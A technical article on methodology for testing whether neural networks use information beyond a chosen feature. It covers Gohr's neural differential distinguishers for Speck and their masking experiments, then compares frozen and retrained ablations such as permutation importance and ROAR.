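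A larger network may not help much. Shahrbejari and Atani, in *Representation vs. Architecture in Neural Differential Distinguishers*, tested three common types of network on four ciphers, with either a single difference or a matrix of several differences as input. The choice of input affected accuracy more consistently than the choice of network. Deeper networks often improved accuracy only slightly and sometimes overfitted on harder tasks. It may therefore be worth presenting T(x) in different but equivalent formats, since one may be easier to learn from.

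Even if every network levels off at the same accuracy, the best accuracy the feature allows may be higher. Gohr's slides mention that straightforward machine learning fails or struggles badly at the simple task of calculating whether a 64-bit number contains an odd or even number of ones. If that parity determined the label, A*(T) would be 100%, yet the networks might all score 50%. Eight-round Speck is a less artificial example, since ordinary training fails there even though the difference alone allows 51.2%.

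An experimenter can estimate the likely shortfall by running the same training procedure on a similar task whose best possible accuracy is known. On Speck, Benamira's networks fell 0.4 to 0.8 points short. If a procedure has fallen short by that much, an advantage of half a point on a new task is weak evidence that the network uses anything beyond the feature.

### Networks that receive several pairs

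A baseline can also be unfair because the classifiers being compared receive different amounts of evidence. Many later networks classify a group of k ciphertext pairs that are either all real or all random, and they are more accurate than a network that receives one pair. This is expected because a single-pair classifier would also be more accurate if it scored k pairs and combined the scores.

The right way to combine them follows from Bayes' rule. Let sᵢ be the probability that pair xᵢ is real, according to a single-pair classifier whose probabilities are correct. With balanced classes, the odds sᵢ/(1 − sᵢ) equal P(xᵢ | real)/P(xᵢ | random), the ratio of the pair's probabilities in the two classes. If the pairs are independent once the label is known, the probability of the whole group in each class is the product of the individual probabilities, so the odds multiply:

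s/(1 − s) = ∏ sᵢ/(1 − sᵢ)

The combined classifier labels a group real when the product of the odds exceeds 1, or equivalently when the sum of the log-odds is positive. Suppose three pairs have scores of 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2. Their odds are 99, ¼ and ¼, which multiply to about 6.2, so the group is real with a probability of 86%. Averaging the scores gives 0.46 and the opposite answer, because it gives too little weight to the much stronger evidence from the first pair. Applying the same formula to the difference table's probabilities instead of the network's scores gives the accuracy ceiling for a group of k differences.

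A rough calculation shows how much improvement to expect. When each pair provides only weak evidence, the sum of k log-odds has a mean that grows in proportion to k and a standard deviation that grows with √k. If the sum is roughly normally distributed and the two classes are roughly symmetrical, then

aₖ ≈ Φ(√k × Φ⁻¹(a₁)),

where a₁ is the accuracy on one pair, aₖ is the accuracy on k pairs and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Benamira and colleagues combined the scores of a seven-round network with a single-pair accuracy of 61.2%, using simple averaging, and their results closely follow this estimate:

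| Pairs in the group | Estimated accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.8% | 73.5% |
| 10 | 81.6% | 80.8% |
| 50 | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The rise from 61.2% to 99.7% therefore requires no new pattern. Benamira and colleagues also trained networks that received the whole group as one input, and these did no better than averaging. With five pairs at six rounds, the group network reached 93.3% and averaging 95.4%. With ten pairs, the figures were 97.7% and 99.0%. Limited training data may explain part of the gap. They kept the total number of pairs at ten million, so a network that took ten pairs per input had only a million examples to learn from.

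Gohr, Leander and Neumann (2022), in *An Assessment of Differential-Neural Distinguishers*, say that a common mistake in the literature is to compare classifiers that use several pairs at once with uncombined single-pair scores. They combined the single-pair scores, as Gohr had done in his original attack, and found that the claimed gains from using several pairs at once were "at most marginal, if not non-existent". According to Gerault and colleagues, several papers had rediscovered the benefit of multiple pairs without recognising that it was already part of Gohr's method.

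The formula is exact only for independent pairs, but many experiments encrypt the whole group under one key. In principle, a network could learn something about that key from one pair, use it on the next, and beat the combined scores. That would be a real discovery, and comparing the network with the combined baseline would reveal it. One team in the survey trained networks with and without a shared key and found no sign of additional features in either case. Wang and colleagues found that when they scrambled one pair in a group, accuracy usually fell to the level of a network given one pair fewer. At five rounds, a network could extract a little extra information under some kinds of scrambling, but they describe the relations between pairs as extremely fragile.

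The estimate can also help identify results that need checking. At eight rounds, the survey lists an accuracy of 56.4% for a network that receives 32 differences at a time. This is close to the 57% or so that combining 32 results from the difference table should give. But the survey also lists 93.9% for a network that receives 32 full ciphertext pairs, whereas combining the scores of Gohr's eight-round network should give only about 58%. Either the 32-pair network uses very strong relations between pairs, although the group that trained it saw no additional features, or the figure belongs to a different setting.

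### Reporting errors and unequal budgets

Gerault and colleagues found more basic faults in the published results. One paper claimed to distinguish seven rounds of a cipher based on 64.9% accuracy on the training data, but accuracy on the validation data was 50.02%. Another used so few examples that its network scored 92% in training and 25% in testing. A third reported 53% from only 1,000 validation examples. With that many examples, random guessing has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the result was less than two standard deviations from chance. Two claims of success against complete ciphers lacked the extraordinary evidence that Gerault and colleagues would require. Most papers gave no margins of error, and many reported only validation accuracy.

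The effect of these faults depends on which network they affect. If an experimenter reports training accuracy for the full-input network, memorised examples can look like use of extra information. If they report it for the network trained on T(x), the score may exceed A*(T), so it no longer serves as a lower bound and can hide a real advantage. Gerault and colleagues recommend reporting training, validation and test results separately with the size of each dataset, measuring accuracy on several freshly generated test sets, publishing the code and trained networks, and stating the amount of computation used. In their updated edition, they still describe comparability as a major challenge for the field.

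Comparing networks with different input formats also requires choosing whether to equalize the number of training examples or the number of pairs. If each network trains on ten million examples, a network that takes ten pairs per example gets 100 million pairs, while a single-pair network gets ten million. If each gets ten million pairs, the group network has only one million examples. Gerault and colleagues consider the first arrangement unfair to the single-pair network and the second unfair to the group network. They cite one study in which fixing the number of pairs led to overfitting and slow, unstable training.

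Counting pairs can also be misleading, because some designs reuse ciphertexts. An attacker who encrypts one plaintext along with eight altered versions of it gets eight pairs from nine ciphertexts, while eight separate pairs require sixteen. The reused ciphertext also makes the pairs dependent, so multiplying their odds is no longer exactly right.

For this reason, Gholizadeh Shahrbejari and Ebrahimi Atani (2026) argue in *Rich Input Representations in Neural Differential Cryptanalysis* that every input format should be reported with the number of ciphertexts it requires. They note that comparisons at equal numbers of examples and at equal numbers of ciphertexts measure different things and may lead to different conclusions. For an attacker who has to obtain each ciphertext, the comparison should use equal numbers of ciphertexts. In their experiments, the advantage of using several differences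 often remained under that condition.

Testing whether a network has learned a relation between pairs requires comparing it with a single-pair network on the same number of ciphertexts per decision, with the single-pair scores combined. The training budget matters less, provided that both networks have enough data for their accuracy to level off. If only the group network has too few examples, it may miss a relation that exists. A shortage for only the single-pair network may make it seem that the group network has learned a relation when the single-pair network was just poorly trained.

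## Randomising everything except the feature

Comparing a network with A*(T) requires a value for A*(T), which few tasks other than Speck provide. An experimenter who can alter the input doesn't need this value. They can replace an input x with a different input x̃ that has the same summary, T(x̃) = T(x), and check whether the trained network can distinguish originals from replacements. If its output depends only on T(x), it can't, because the output is the same for both.

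### The same-summary test

For a classifier with two labels, 1 and 0, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw an example x with label 1 and compute its summary t = T(x).
2. Draw a replacement x̃ at random from the label-0 inputs that have the same summary t.
3. Build a test set of half originals and half replacements, starting from a fresh x each time.
4. Run the trained network on this set with its usual threshold and without retraining. Count the answer 1 as correct for an original and the answer 0 as correct for a replacement.
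5. Compare the accuracy with 50%.

To see why 50% is the right comparison, take a network that depends only on T(x), and let r(t) be the probability that it answers 1 when the summary is t. For an ordinary network r(t) is 0 or 1, but it can lie in between if the network breaks ties at random. Every replacement copies the summary of an original, so summaries have the same distribution in both halves of the test set. The network therefore answers 1 equally often in both halves, with probability ρ = E[r(T(x))]. It is right on a share ρ of the originals and 1 − ρ of the replacements, which gives

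accuracy = ½ρ + ½(1 − ρ) = ½

This holds for any threshold, however well the network does its original task. A score reliably above or below 50% therefore refutes the hypothesis that the network depends only on T(x), although a score below 50% would mean that the rest of the input shifts the network's output towards the wrong answer.

The same calculation for an arbitrary network shows what the excess measures. Let a₁(t) be the share of label-1 inputs with summary t to which the network answers 1, and a₀(t) the corresponding share of label-0 inputs. Then

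accuracy = ½ + ½ E[a₁(T(x)) − a₀(T(x))],

where the average runs over label-1 examples. The score can exceed 50% only if the network's answers vary with the label among inputs that share a summary, which is the definition of using information beyond T(x). A positive result also shows that the input contains such information, since no network could pick up a difference that wasn't there.

### Gohr's real differences experiment

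Gohr applied this test to his Speck networks and called it the real differences experiment. The originals are real pairs (C, C′), and the replacements are masked pairs (C ⊕ M, C′ ⊕ M), where M is a random 32-bit string drawn separately for each pair. The mask cancels out of the difference, so each replacement has the same summary as its original.

In *Can AI Beat Cryptographers*, Gerault describes the experiment as a sampling procedure that draws a new plaintext and a new key for every pair, real or masked. A masked pair is therefore not an altered copy of a real pair elsewhere in the test set. Benamira and colleagues stress that Gohr did not retrain the networks, which had been trained to tell real pairs from random ones and never shown a masked pair.

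The networks could still tell real pairs from masked ones. In the table below, the accuracies come from Gohr's experiment, and the last three columns show how often each network classifies a pair as real. The figures for real and random pairs come from his original test. The figure for masked pairs is calculated from the accuracy and the figure for real pairs, because the accuracy is the average of the share of real pairs accepted and the share of masked pairs rejected. All figures are percentages.

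| Rounds | Accuracy, real against masked | "Real" on real pairs | "Real" on masked pairs | "Real" on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.7 | 90.4 | 49.0 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 60.6 | 72.4 | 51.2 | 14.7 |
| 7 | 55.1 | 53.3 | 43.1 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 50.7 | 51.9 | 50.5 | 49.2 |

A classifier that looked up the difference in the table would accept masked pairs at the same rate as real ones. The five-round network accepts 90.4% of real pairs but only 49.0% of masked pairs, so it must be using the values of the ciphertexts as well as their difference.

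The fall from 49.0% to 4.6% also shows that the network uses the difference. In both masked and random pairs, the ciphertext C is uniformly random and independent of the difference. Only the distribution of the differences distinguishes the two kinds of pair, so a network that ignored the difference would accept them equally often. A score above A*(T) could not have shown this, because a network can exceed that ceiling without using T(x).

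The excess of 20.7 points at five rounds is not comparable with the network's lead of 1.8 points over the table. In the original task, the difference alone is enough to classify most cases correctly, so the ciphertext values can raise accuracy only in the cases where the difference gives the wrong answer. In the masking test, every masked pair has a difference that a real pair produced, so the difference is no help and the network has to rely entirely on the values.

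Benamira and colleagues ran a version of the test on one difference at a time. They took 100,000 real five-round pairs, kept those that the network scored above 0.9, and listed the most frequent differences among them. For each difference, they generated 10,000 pairs with that difference and otherwise random values. A network that used only the difference would have to classify either all 10,000 pairs as real or none of them. For the 1,000 most frequent differences, the network typically classified about 75% of the pairs as real. There were exceptions even near the top of the list. The network classified 75% of pairs with the difference 0xbe26/eaa4 as real but only 38% of those with 0x8626/caa4, although the two differences had occurred almost equally often.

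Anyone can repeat Gohr's version, because *deep speck* includes a script that runs the supplied networks on both the original task and the masked one.

### Choosing the replacements

Masking works so well on Speck because a masked pair with difference δ has exactly the same distribution as a random pair with difference δ. Each difference δ belongs to 2³² ordered pairs, one for each value of C, and a random pair with that difference is equally likely to be any of them. XORing a uniformly random M into both members of a pair keeps the difference and also makes all 2³² pairs equally likely, whatever the original pair was. One XOR is therefore enough to produce the label-0 input with the right summary that step 2 of the procedure requires.

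This also means that any masked pair could have appeared in the training data as a random pair. Only the mix of differences is unusual. Telling real pairs from masked pairs with the same difference is the task the network was trained on, with the difference held fixed.

Other tasks rarely have anything so convenient. The obvious way to imitate it is uniform resampling, which gives every input with the right summary the same chance of selection. The alternative is conditional resampling, which selects among those inputs in proportion to how often they occur in the data, that is, from P(x | T(x)). The two methods agree only if all inputs with the same summary are equally common, which is far from true of images with the same average brightness. Almost every grid of pixels with a given brightness looks like static, so a uniform draw would practically never produce a photograph.

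Under uniform resampling, a score above 50% still proves that the network's answers do not depend on T(x) alone, but it no longer proves that the network uses information about the label. Suppose one bit of the input is 0 in every example of both classes. The bit then carries no information about the label, and training does not determine how the network responds when it is 1. Suppose also that the network answers 0 whenever the bit is 1, otherwise decides by T(x) alone, and answers 1 to 90% of the originals. Uniform resampling sets the bit to 1 in half of the replacements, so the network answers 1 to only 45% of them. Its accuracy is ½(0.90 + 0.55) = 72.5%, which is higher than Gohr's five-round score, and all of the excess over 50% comes from the uninformative bit. Conditional resampling leaves the bit at 0 and gives the correct result of 50%.

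Conditional resampling is easy to get wrong because "the data" can mean either the label-0 examples or the pool of both classes. If both originals and replacements come from the pool, they have the same distribution, and every network scores 50% whatever it has learned. If the originals have label 1 and the replacements come from the pool, the test works but is less sensitive. For example, if 90% of the inputs with a given summary have label 1, then 90% of their replacements also have label 1, and the contrast shrinks to a tenth of its size. Step 2 avoids this by drawing replacements only from label 0. The pool is the better choice for measuring an ordinary drop, where the experimenter keeps each example's original label and wants the altered inputs to look like typical data.

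Conditional resampling is easy if the summary has few possible values, since the experimenter can pick another example with the same summary at random. With millions of possible values, exact matches become rare, and the experimenter has to build a model that generates suitable inputs. Any flaw in that model may make the replacements distinguishable from real inputs.

### A mask that should change nothing

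Gohr also ran a control in which the mask repeated one random 16-bit word a, so that M = (a, a), instead of using 32 independent random bits. This XORs a into the left and right words of both ciphertexts.

The round function shows why this should have no effect. Let l and r be the words that enter the last round for the first text, l* and r* those for the second, and k the last round key. Write s for the sum (l ⋙ 7) + r mod 2¹⁶, and s* for the corresponding sum in the second text. Then the four output words are

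C_L = s ⊕ k

C_R = (r ⋘ 2) ⊕ s ⊕ k

C′_L = s* ⊕ k

C′_R = (r* ⋘ 2) ⊕ s* ⊕ k

The last round key k appears once in each of the four words, so XORing a into all of them has the same effect as replacing k with k ⊕ a. If k is uniformly random and independent of everything that happened in earlier rounds, then so is k ⊕ a, and the masked pairs have the same distribution as the unmasked ones. In that case, no classifier could tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

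A network could beat 50% only if the last round key were partly predictable from the earlier ones. This is impossible at five rounds. A random plaintext makes the state after round one uniformly random whatever the first round key is, and the difference at that point is fixed, so the ciphertext pair depends only on the other four round keys. Speck's key schedule maps the 64-bit main key reversibly to any four consecutive 16-bit round keys, so these four are independent. From six rounds on, at least five round keys matter. They can't all be independent, because Speck computes them from only 64 bits, so the control then tests whether a network exploits the key schedule.

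Gohr's networks could not tell the pairs apart under this mask, and Bao and colleagues conclude from this that the networks do not exploit the key schedule. Their conclusion fits a remark in Gohr's slides that his key-recovery attack, which relies on these networks, works about equally well against a version of Speck with independent round keys.

Bao and colleagues then repeated the control with newly trained networks at six rounds. A network trained to tell ordinary real pairs from random ones reached 79.06%, and one trained on real pairs with the same-word mask reached 79.11%. They could not train a network to tell the unmasked pairs from the masked ones.

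They also worked out which information the mask leaves intact. XORing an odd number of the four words leaves one copy of k, so the result is random, while XORing an even number cancels k. Everything that survives can be computed from three 16-bit words: the two halves of the difference, C_L ⊕ C′_L and C_R ⊕ C′_R, and the XOR of the two halves of one ciphertext, C_L ⊕ C_R. If the round keys are independent, even a perfect classifier could use only these 48 bits of the 64 it receives.

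Gohr's full mask preserves only the two halves of the difference. The only thing it destroys that the control does not is C_L ⊕ C_R, so this word must account for the networks' success in the real differences experiment. The retrained networks' results are consistent with this. With the full mask, Bao's six-round network reached 75.58%, about three and a half points below the two networks above.

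This control is useful because its result changes when the last round key is not fully random. Bao and colleagues found such cases in the related-key setting, where the two plaintexts are encrypted under different keys with a chosen difference between them. The accuracies below, in percent, are for networks trained to tell real pairs from random ones. The nine-round networks differ in the sequence of key differences the experimenters imposed, and this sequence can restrict the bits of the last round key.

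| Network | Unmasked | Same-word mask | Last round key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 rounds, single key | 79.06 | 79.11 | no bias found |
| 9 rounds, related keys, sequence A | 75.31 | 75.34 | no bias found |
| 9 rounds, related keys, sequence B | 75.74 | 75.29 | one bit is 0 three-quarters of the time |
| 9 rounds, related keys, sequence C | 77.46 | 75.39 | one bit is always 1 |

In sequence C, one key bit is always 1, so it doesn't hide the corresponding bit of the last addition's result from the network. The random word a does hide it, and accuracy falls by two points. Bao and colleagues noticed the problem because sequences B and C differ only in the last round key's difference and should have given equal accuracy. When they fixed the biased bit in sequence B at 0 and retrained the network, its accuracy rose almost to sequence C's level.

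### Sampling error

Whether a score reliably exceeds 50% depends on the number of test examples. If a network's true accuracy is p and it classifies n independent examples, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p near 0.5 and n = 1,000,000, the standard error is 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. Benamira and colleagues give margins of ±0.00091 for the masking result at five rounds and ±0.001 at eight. Each margin is twice the standard error of its result for a million examples, so it covers roughly 95% of the sampling variation.

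At eight rounds, the accuracy of 50.7% is 0.7 points above chance, or about 14 standard errors, which would practically never happen by luck. By comparison, the eight-round network's lead over the difference table, 51.4% against 51.2%, is about four standard errors, counting only the network's own sampling error. Bao and colleagues later tested both classifiers again on a larger set of 2²⁴ pairs (about 16.8 million) and found 51.35% for the network and 51.16% for the table. If each figure comes from a separate sample of that size, the gap is about 11 standard errors.

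The other doubt about the eight-round comparison would remain even with more data, because the table relies on the Markov assumption and may understate the true ceiling by a fraction of a point. The masking test avoids this problem because it uses pairs from the actual cipher, and its 50% benchmark is exact for any distribution of differences. Its eight-round result is therefore firmer evidence than the comparison with the table, even though the excess is only 0.7 points.

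By the same formula, an excess of e equals z standard errors when the sample has about n = z²/(4e²) examples. With z = 5, the five-round excess of 20.7 points requires around 150 examples, the eight-round excess around 130,000, and a lead of 0.2 points over a known ceiling about 1.6 million.

These calculations assume independent examples. An experimenter may instead test each original together with its own masked copy. Both contain the same difference, so the network's answers to them tend to agree, and subtracting one answer from the other cancels much of the random variation. The standard error is then usually smaller, but the formula above no longer gives it. It is instead the standard deviation of the pairs' scores divided by the square root of the number of pairs, with each pair counted as a single observation.

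### When a frozen network finds nothing

A frozen network that scores 50% gives much weaker evidence than one that reliably scores 51%. The network was trained for a different task, so it may not use extra information that another network would. A null result could at most show that this one network doesn't use the information, and even that is doubtful, because the network may use it without changing its answers.

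Suppose that a certain difference makes a pair 20 times as likely to be real as random, and that the ciphertext values with this difference come in two kinds. Masked pairs contain both kinds equally often, but three-quarters of real pairs are of the second kind. By Bayes' rule, a network that uses both the difference and the kind multiplies the odds of 20 to 1 by 0.25/0.5 for the first kind and by 0.75/0.5 for the second, which gives 10 to 1 or 30 to 1. It classifies both kinds as real, so its accuracy on the masking test is 50%, even though its output scores separate the two kinds perfectly. A classifier built for the masking test would label the first kind "masked" and the second "original", and reach ½(0.75 + 0.5) = 62.5%.

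The network's threshold balances the ciphertext values against the evidence from the difference, but in the masking test the difference is no longer evidence. The experimenter can avoid this problem without retraining by comparing the network's scores instead of its classifications. Originals and replacements with the same difference start from the same odds, so if the originals score higher on average, the network is using their values.

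Training a new network to separate originals from replacements is a stronger test, because the network can learn its own threshold and use any pattern that distinguishes them, including patterns of no use in the original task. If it also ends up at 50% accuracy, this is evidence about the data and not just about one network. Gohr had shown that his networks did not react to the same-word mask. Bao and colleagues added to this null result by showing that a network trained specifically to detect the mask at six rounds also failed to do so.

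Failed training still doesn't prove that there is nothing to find, since networks can miss patterns that are hard to learn. A useful check is to run the same training on the full 32-bit mask, a task we know can be solved because Gohr's frozen six-round network already scores 60.6% on it. If training succeeds there but fails on the same-word mask, the failure is stronger evidence that there is nothing to find. The round function also gives an independent reason to expect failure on the same-word mask, which an experimenter working with images or text would rarely have.

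Hwang and colleagues built the same-summary condition into the training data. They studied boomerang attacks, which work with quartets of texts. The attacker encrypts two plaintexts with a chosen difference, XORs another chosen difference into both ciphertexts and decrypts the results. In a right quartet, the differences between the four texts develop as the attack requires. Hwang and colleagues trained a network that receives only the original ciphertext pair, and they matched the positive and negative examples on the difference observed in that pair. This matching limits a classifier that uses only the difference to 50% accuracy, so the experimenter knows A*(T) without a table, and any accuracy above 50% on new examples must come from the ciphertext values. When they analysed the trained network, they found that its dominant patterns depended on those values.

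## Why frozen and retrained networks give different drops

Gohr trained his networks to separate real pairs from random ones, so their accuracy at separating real pairs from masked ones is not itself a drop. The published rates are enough to calculate one, and for the five-round network it is 20.7 points. That is nine times the drop from comparing the same network with the one that Benamira and colleagues trained on the difference alone.

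### Three drops from the same starting accuracy

Suppose an experimenter XORs a fresh random mask into both ciphertexts of every test pair, real or random, and leaves the five-round network as it is. A masked random pair is just another random pair, so the network still rejects 95.4% of them. It accepts 49.0% of masked real pairs, compared with 90.4% of unmasked ones. With balanced classes, its accuracy is therefore

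½(0.490 + 0.954) = 0.722,

which is 20.7 points below the original 92.9%. The rate for random pairs is the same before and after masking, so it cancels:

frozen drop = ½(share of real pairs accepted − share of masked real pairs accepted)

This always equals the accuracy in the masking experiment minus 50 points. The table gives results for five to seven rounds, with accuracy in percent and drops in percentage points.

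| Rounds | Frozen network's accuracy, all inputs masked | Frozen drop | Retrained drop | Gap to the difference table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.2 | 20.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 68.2 | 10.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 56.5 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The frozen figures are calculated from reported rates, not measured in a new run. The calculation assumes balanced classes and the same threshold of 0.5 for masked and unmasked pairs. If only one test pair in ten were real, masking would affect only that tenth, and the frozen drop at five rounds would shrink to 0.1 × 41.4, or 4.1 points.

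The frozen drop reflects how much this network relies on the ciphertext values, and the retrained drop reflects how much accuracy a learner loses if it never has them. The gap to the table is the minimum accuracy an ideal classifier would lose without the values. The loss could be larger because such a classifier might score more than 92.9% on the full input.

Masking leaves the difference intact, so a classifier that looks up the difference in the table would still score 91.1% on masked pairs, while the frozen network scores 72.2%. Thus 18.9 points of the network's 20.7-point drop occur because it uses the information still in the input poorly. In training, a pair with a plausible difference but unlikely values was usually random, and the network learned to reject such pairs. Masking turns many real pairs into pairs of this kind without changing their label, so the learned rule now causes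 errors. A network trained on the difference alone never learns this rule.

The number of rounds at which the ciphertext values appear to matter most depends on the measure. The frozen drop roughly halves with each extra round, while the gap to the table is largest at six rounds.

### Shuffled features and impossible inputs

Unfamiliar inputs can't explain the frozen drop on Speck, because any masked pair could have occurred in training as a random pair. Setting the first ciphertext to zeros and the second to the difference would preserve the same summary, but unfamiliarity could then explain a drop. Ten million random pairs contain on average only 0.002 with an all-zero first ciphertext, so the network would almost certainly never have seen one, and its training would not have determined how it responds to them.

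The same problem has caused a long dispute about permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests (models that combine many decision trees). The method scores a feature by shuffling its values among the examples, running the trained model on the shuffled data and measuring how much the model's error rises. This is a frozen ablation whose summary T(x) keeps every feature except one. The replacement values come from that feature's overall distribution, regardless of the example's other features.

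*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) objects that shuffling forces models to extrapolate. If a dataset records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) adds the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

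Extrapolation is not the only reason why shuffling and retraining disagree, as linear regression shows. Suppose a linear model fits the data well and multiplies the feature x by a coefficient β. Hooker and Mentch derive how much its average squared error rises under different ablations:

- Shuffling x: 2β² Var(x)
- Replacing x with a random value that fits the other features: 2β² Var(x | others)
- Removing x and fitting a new model: β² Var(x | others)

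Here Var(x | others) is the variance that remains in x once the other features are known. For example, if β and Var(x) are both 1, x has a correlation of 0.9 with one other feature, and both features are normally distributed, then Var(x | others) is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The three results are then 2, 0.38 and 0.19.

If the true relationship is linear everywhere, none of these numbers includes extrapolation error. The first is large because shuffling also destroys the part of x that could be predicted from the other feature. The second is twice the third because the frozen model multiplies a random replacement by β as if it were the true value, which adds the replacement's own variation to the error. The retrained model instead estimates x's contribution from the other features. The frozen model's drop can therefore exceed the retrained model's even when every replacement is realistic.

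Flexible models add extrapolation error to this. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depends linearly on ten features, five of which have a coefficient of 1. When two of those five had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked them above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for linear models.

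A smaller simulation shows how this happens. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁. A random forest learned the right pattern where there were data. There were almost no examples with a high x₁ and a low x₂, so in that region each tree averaged outcomes from whichever part of the data its splits reached, and the predictions varied with x₂. Shuffling x₂ moved many examples into such regions and made an irrelevant feature look important. A hundred neural networks trained on data of this kind had a different problem, disagreeing with one another much more in the empty regions than near the data.

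Extrapolation can produce absurd scores on real data. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to the Boston Housing data, which has 506 records and 13 features for predicting house values. The model explained about 92% of the variation in its test data. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the model's mean squared error by about 220. A model that ignored every feature and always guessed the mean would have an error of only about 84, the variance of the house values, so losing the information in ZN can't explain the rise.

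Borgonovo and colleagues then restricted the shuffling to plausible values. They converted each feature to a normal scale, predicted it from the others, shuffled only the prediction errors and converted the results back. The rise for ZN fell from 220 to 0.72. Another method, which generates artificial copies of the features with similar correlations, reduced the rise only to 54. Realistic replacement is clearly better than free shuffling here, but the result still depends heavily on the method used to generate realistic values. A random forest trained on the same data was much less sensitive to the choice of method.

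### Removing and retraining

Retraining avoids unfamiliar inputs because the network learns from examples altered in the same way as the test examples. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to images in a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". (This is Sara Hooker, not Giles Hooker, who wrote the paper on permutation.) ROAR compares saliency methods, which score each pixel by its apparent importance to a trained network's answer. For each method, Hooker and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trained five networks from scratch and averaged their accuracy. They rated a method higher if it caused a larger drop in accuracy.

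As a control, they removed pixels at random. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, their network scored 76.68% on intact images. With 90% of the pixels removed, the frozen network scored 0.5%, a drop of 76.2 points, while newly trained networks scored 63.53%, a drop of 13.2 points. Most of the information about the category had survived, but the frozen network could not use it because it had never seen photographs with so many pixels removed.

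Hooker and colleagues also built a small dataset with 16 features, only four of which depend on the label. When they removed the other 12 features first, a frozen linear model quickly lost accuracy, but a refitted one lost none until they began removing the four informative ones. They conclude that the frozen test wrongly makes the 12 features look informative.

The formula that generated the data suggests a different interpretation. All 16 features contain the same random noise in different proportions, so a linear model can use the 12 to cancel the noise in the four informative features, and the frozen model did. A refitted model doesn't need the 12 because it can cancel the noise using the four alone. The frozen result therefore correctly shows that the original model used the 12 features, even though refitting correctly shows that a learner doesn't need them.

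Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different network from the one that produced the saliency scores. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network. If accuracy does not fall, the original network may not have used those pixels, or the remaining pixels may contain the same information.

Pagliaro and La Barbera (2026) write in *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* that permuting a feature shows whether a trained model relies on it, while retraining without it shows how much performance would suffer if the feature were unavailable. They recommend retraining for their own field, where many features are calculated from one another and shuffling one creates combinations that can't occur in nature.

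Their preliminary results also show that the drop after retraining depends on the training method, so it isn't a general measure of a feature's importance. They trained classifiers to separate gamma rays from other particles in simulated data from several telescopes, then retrained them without one feature at a time. Removing the width of the image lowered a random forest's quality score by 1.44, from 5.79. It lowered the score of LightGBM, which builds its decision trees one after another, by only 0.13, from 6.73. LightGBM's score fell far more, by 1.02, without a feature that measures distance.

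### What a new network can still learn

A new network may also learn from features that the original never used. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call the information left after the removal "residual information". This information can remain because the original network was poorly trained and missed useful features, or because the network relied on one of several features that contain the same information. In either case, the retrained accuracy stays high even if the removed features were exactly the ones the original network depended on.

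Cai and colleagues prove that removing features can even make a remaining feature more informative. Saliency methods give a feature a negative score if it counts against the network's answer, and ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so those with negative scores remain. Suppose visible wheels are strong evidence for "bicycle" and weaker evidence for "car". In bicycle pictures the wheels have high scores, so ROAR removes them. In car pictures they may have negative scores because they are stronger evidence for "bicycle", so they stay. If no other category has wheels, every picture that still shows them is a car, and the new network can use wheels to identify cars even though they were ambiguous in the original data.

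They suggest ranking features by the absolute value of their scores, or keeping the highest-scoring features and removing the rest. In their small experiments, three well-known saliency methods did worse than random removal under ROAR, as Hooker and colleagues had found for many such methods. Keeping the top features instead gave a consistent ranking, with the method they expected to be best in first place. This is only modest support for their approach, because they judge the test by whether its results agree with the theory behind the methods being tested.

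They also propose a compromise between freezing and retraining. They keep the original network's hidden layers and retrain only the final layer on the altered inputs, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes. The network can then adapt to the alteration, but only by reweighting features it has already learned. On Speck, retraining only the final layer on masked pairs would show how many of the 18.9 recoverable points this reweighting restores.

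The shape of the removed region matters as well as its size. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle from bird photographs, and retrained a network on each version. The percentages below are the retrained networks' accuracies.

| Share of image removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
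| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

Neither kind of removal depends on what a network uses. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so scattered gaps leave most of the picture recognisable, while a rectangle can cover the whole bird.

A saliency method can therefore improve its ROAR result just by marking compact regions. Song and colleagues confirmed this by blurring the saliency maps before choosing which pixels to remove. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but in 76 of 81 comparisons it lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement under ROAR. Anyone who tests a hypothesis about an image region by removing it therefore needs a control region of the same shape, not just the same number of random pixels.

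### When the input determines what to remove

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a network retrained under ROAR can use the positions of the missing pixels as an additional cue. If a saliency method marks the outline of a bird and the experimenter blanks those pixels, the blank pixels still show the bird's shape.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) prove in *Hide&Seek* that such leakage can hide a feature's importance for many inputs. They study systems in which a selector network chooses the important features separately for each input, and a predictor network predicts the label from that choice. The two networks train together, with a reward for choosing few features, and a fixed value such as zero replaces each feature the selector leaves out.

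In one of their examples, a shop sells ice cream whenever the temperature is at least 25°C and never on colder days. Temperature determines the label, so the selector should always choose it. But the selector can leave it out on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a zero in that position means "warm". The predictions remain perfect, but temperature is marked as unimportant on all those days.

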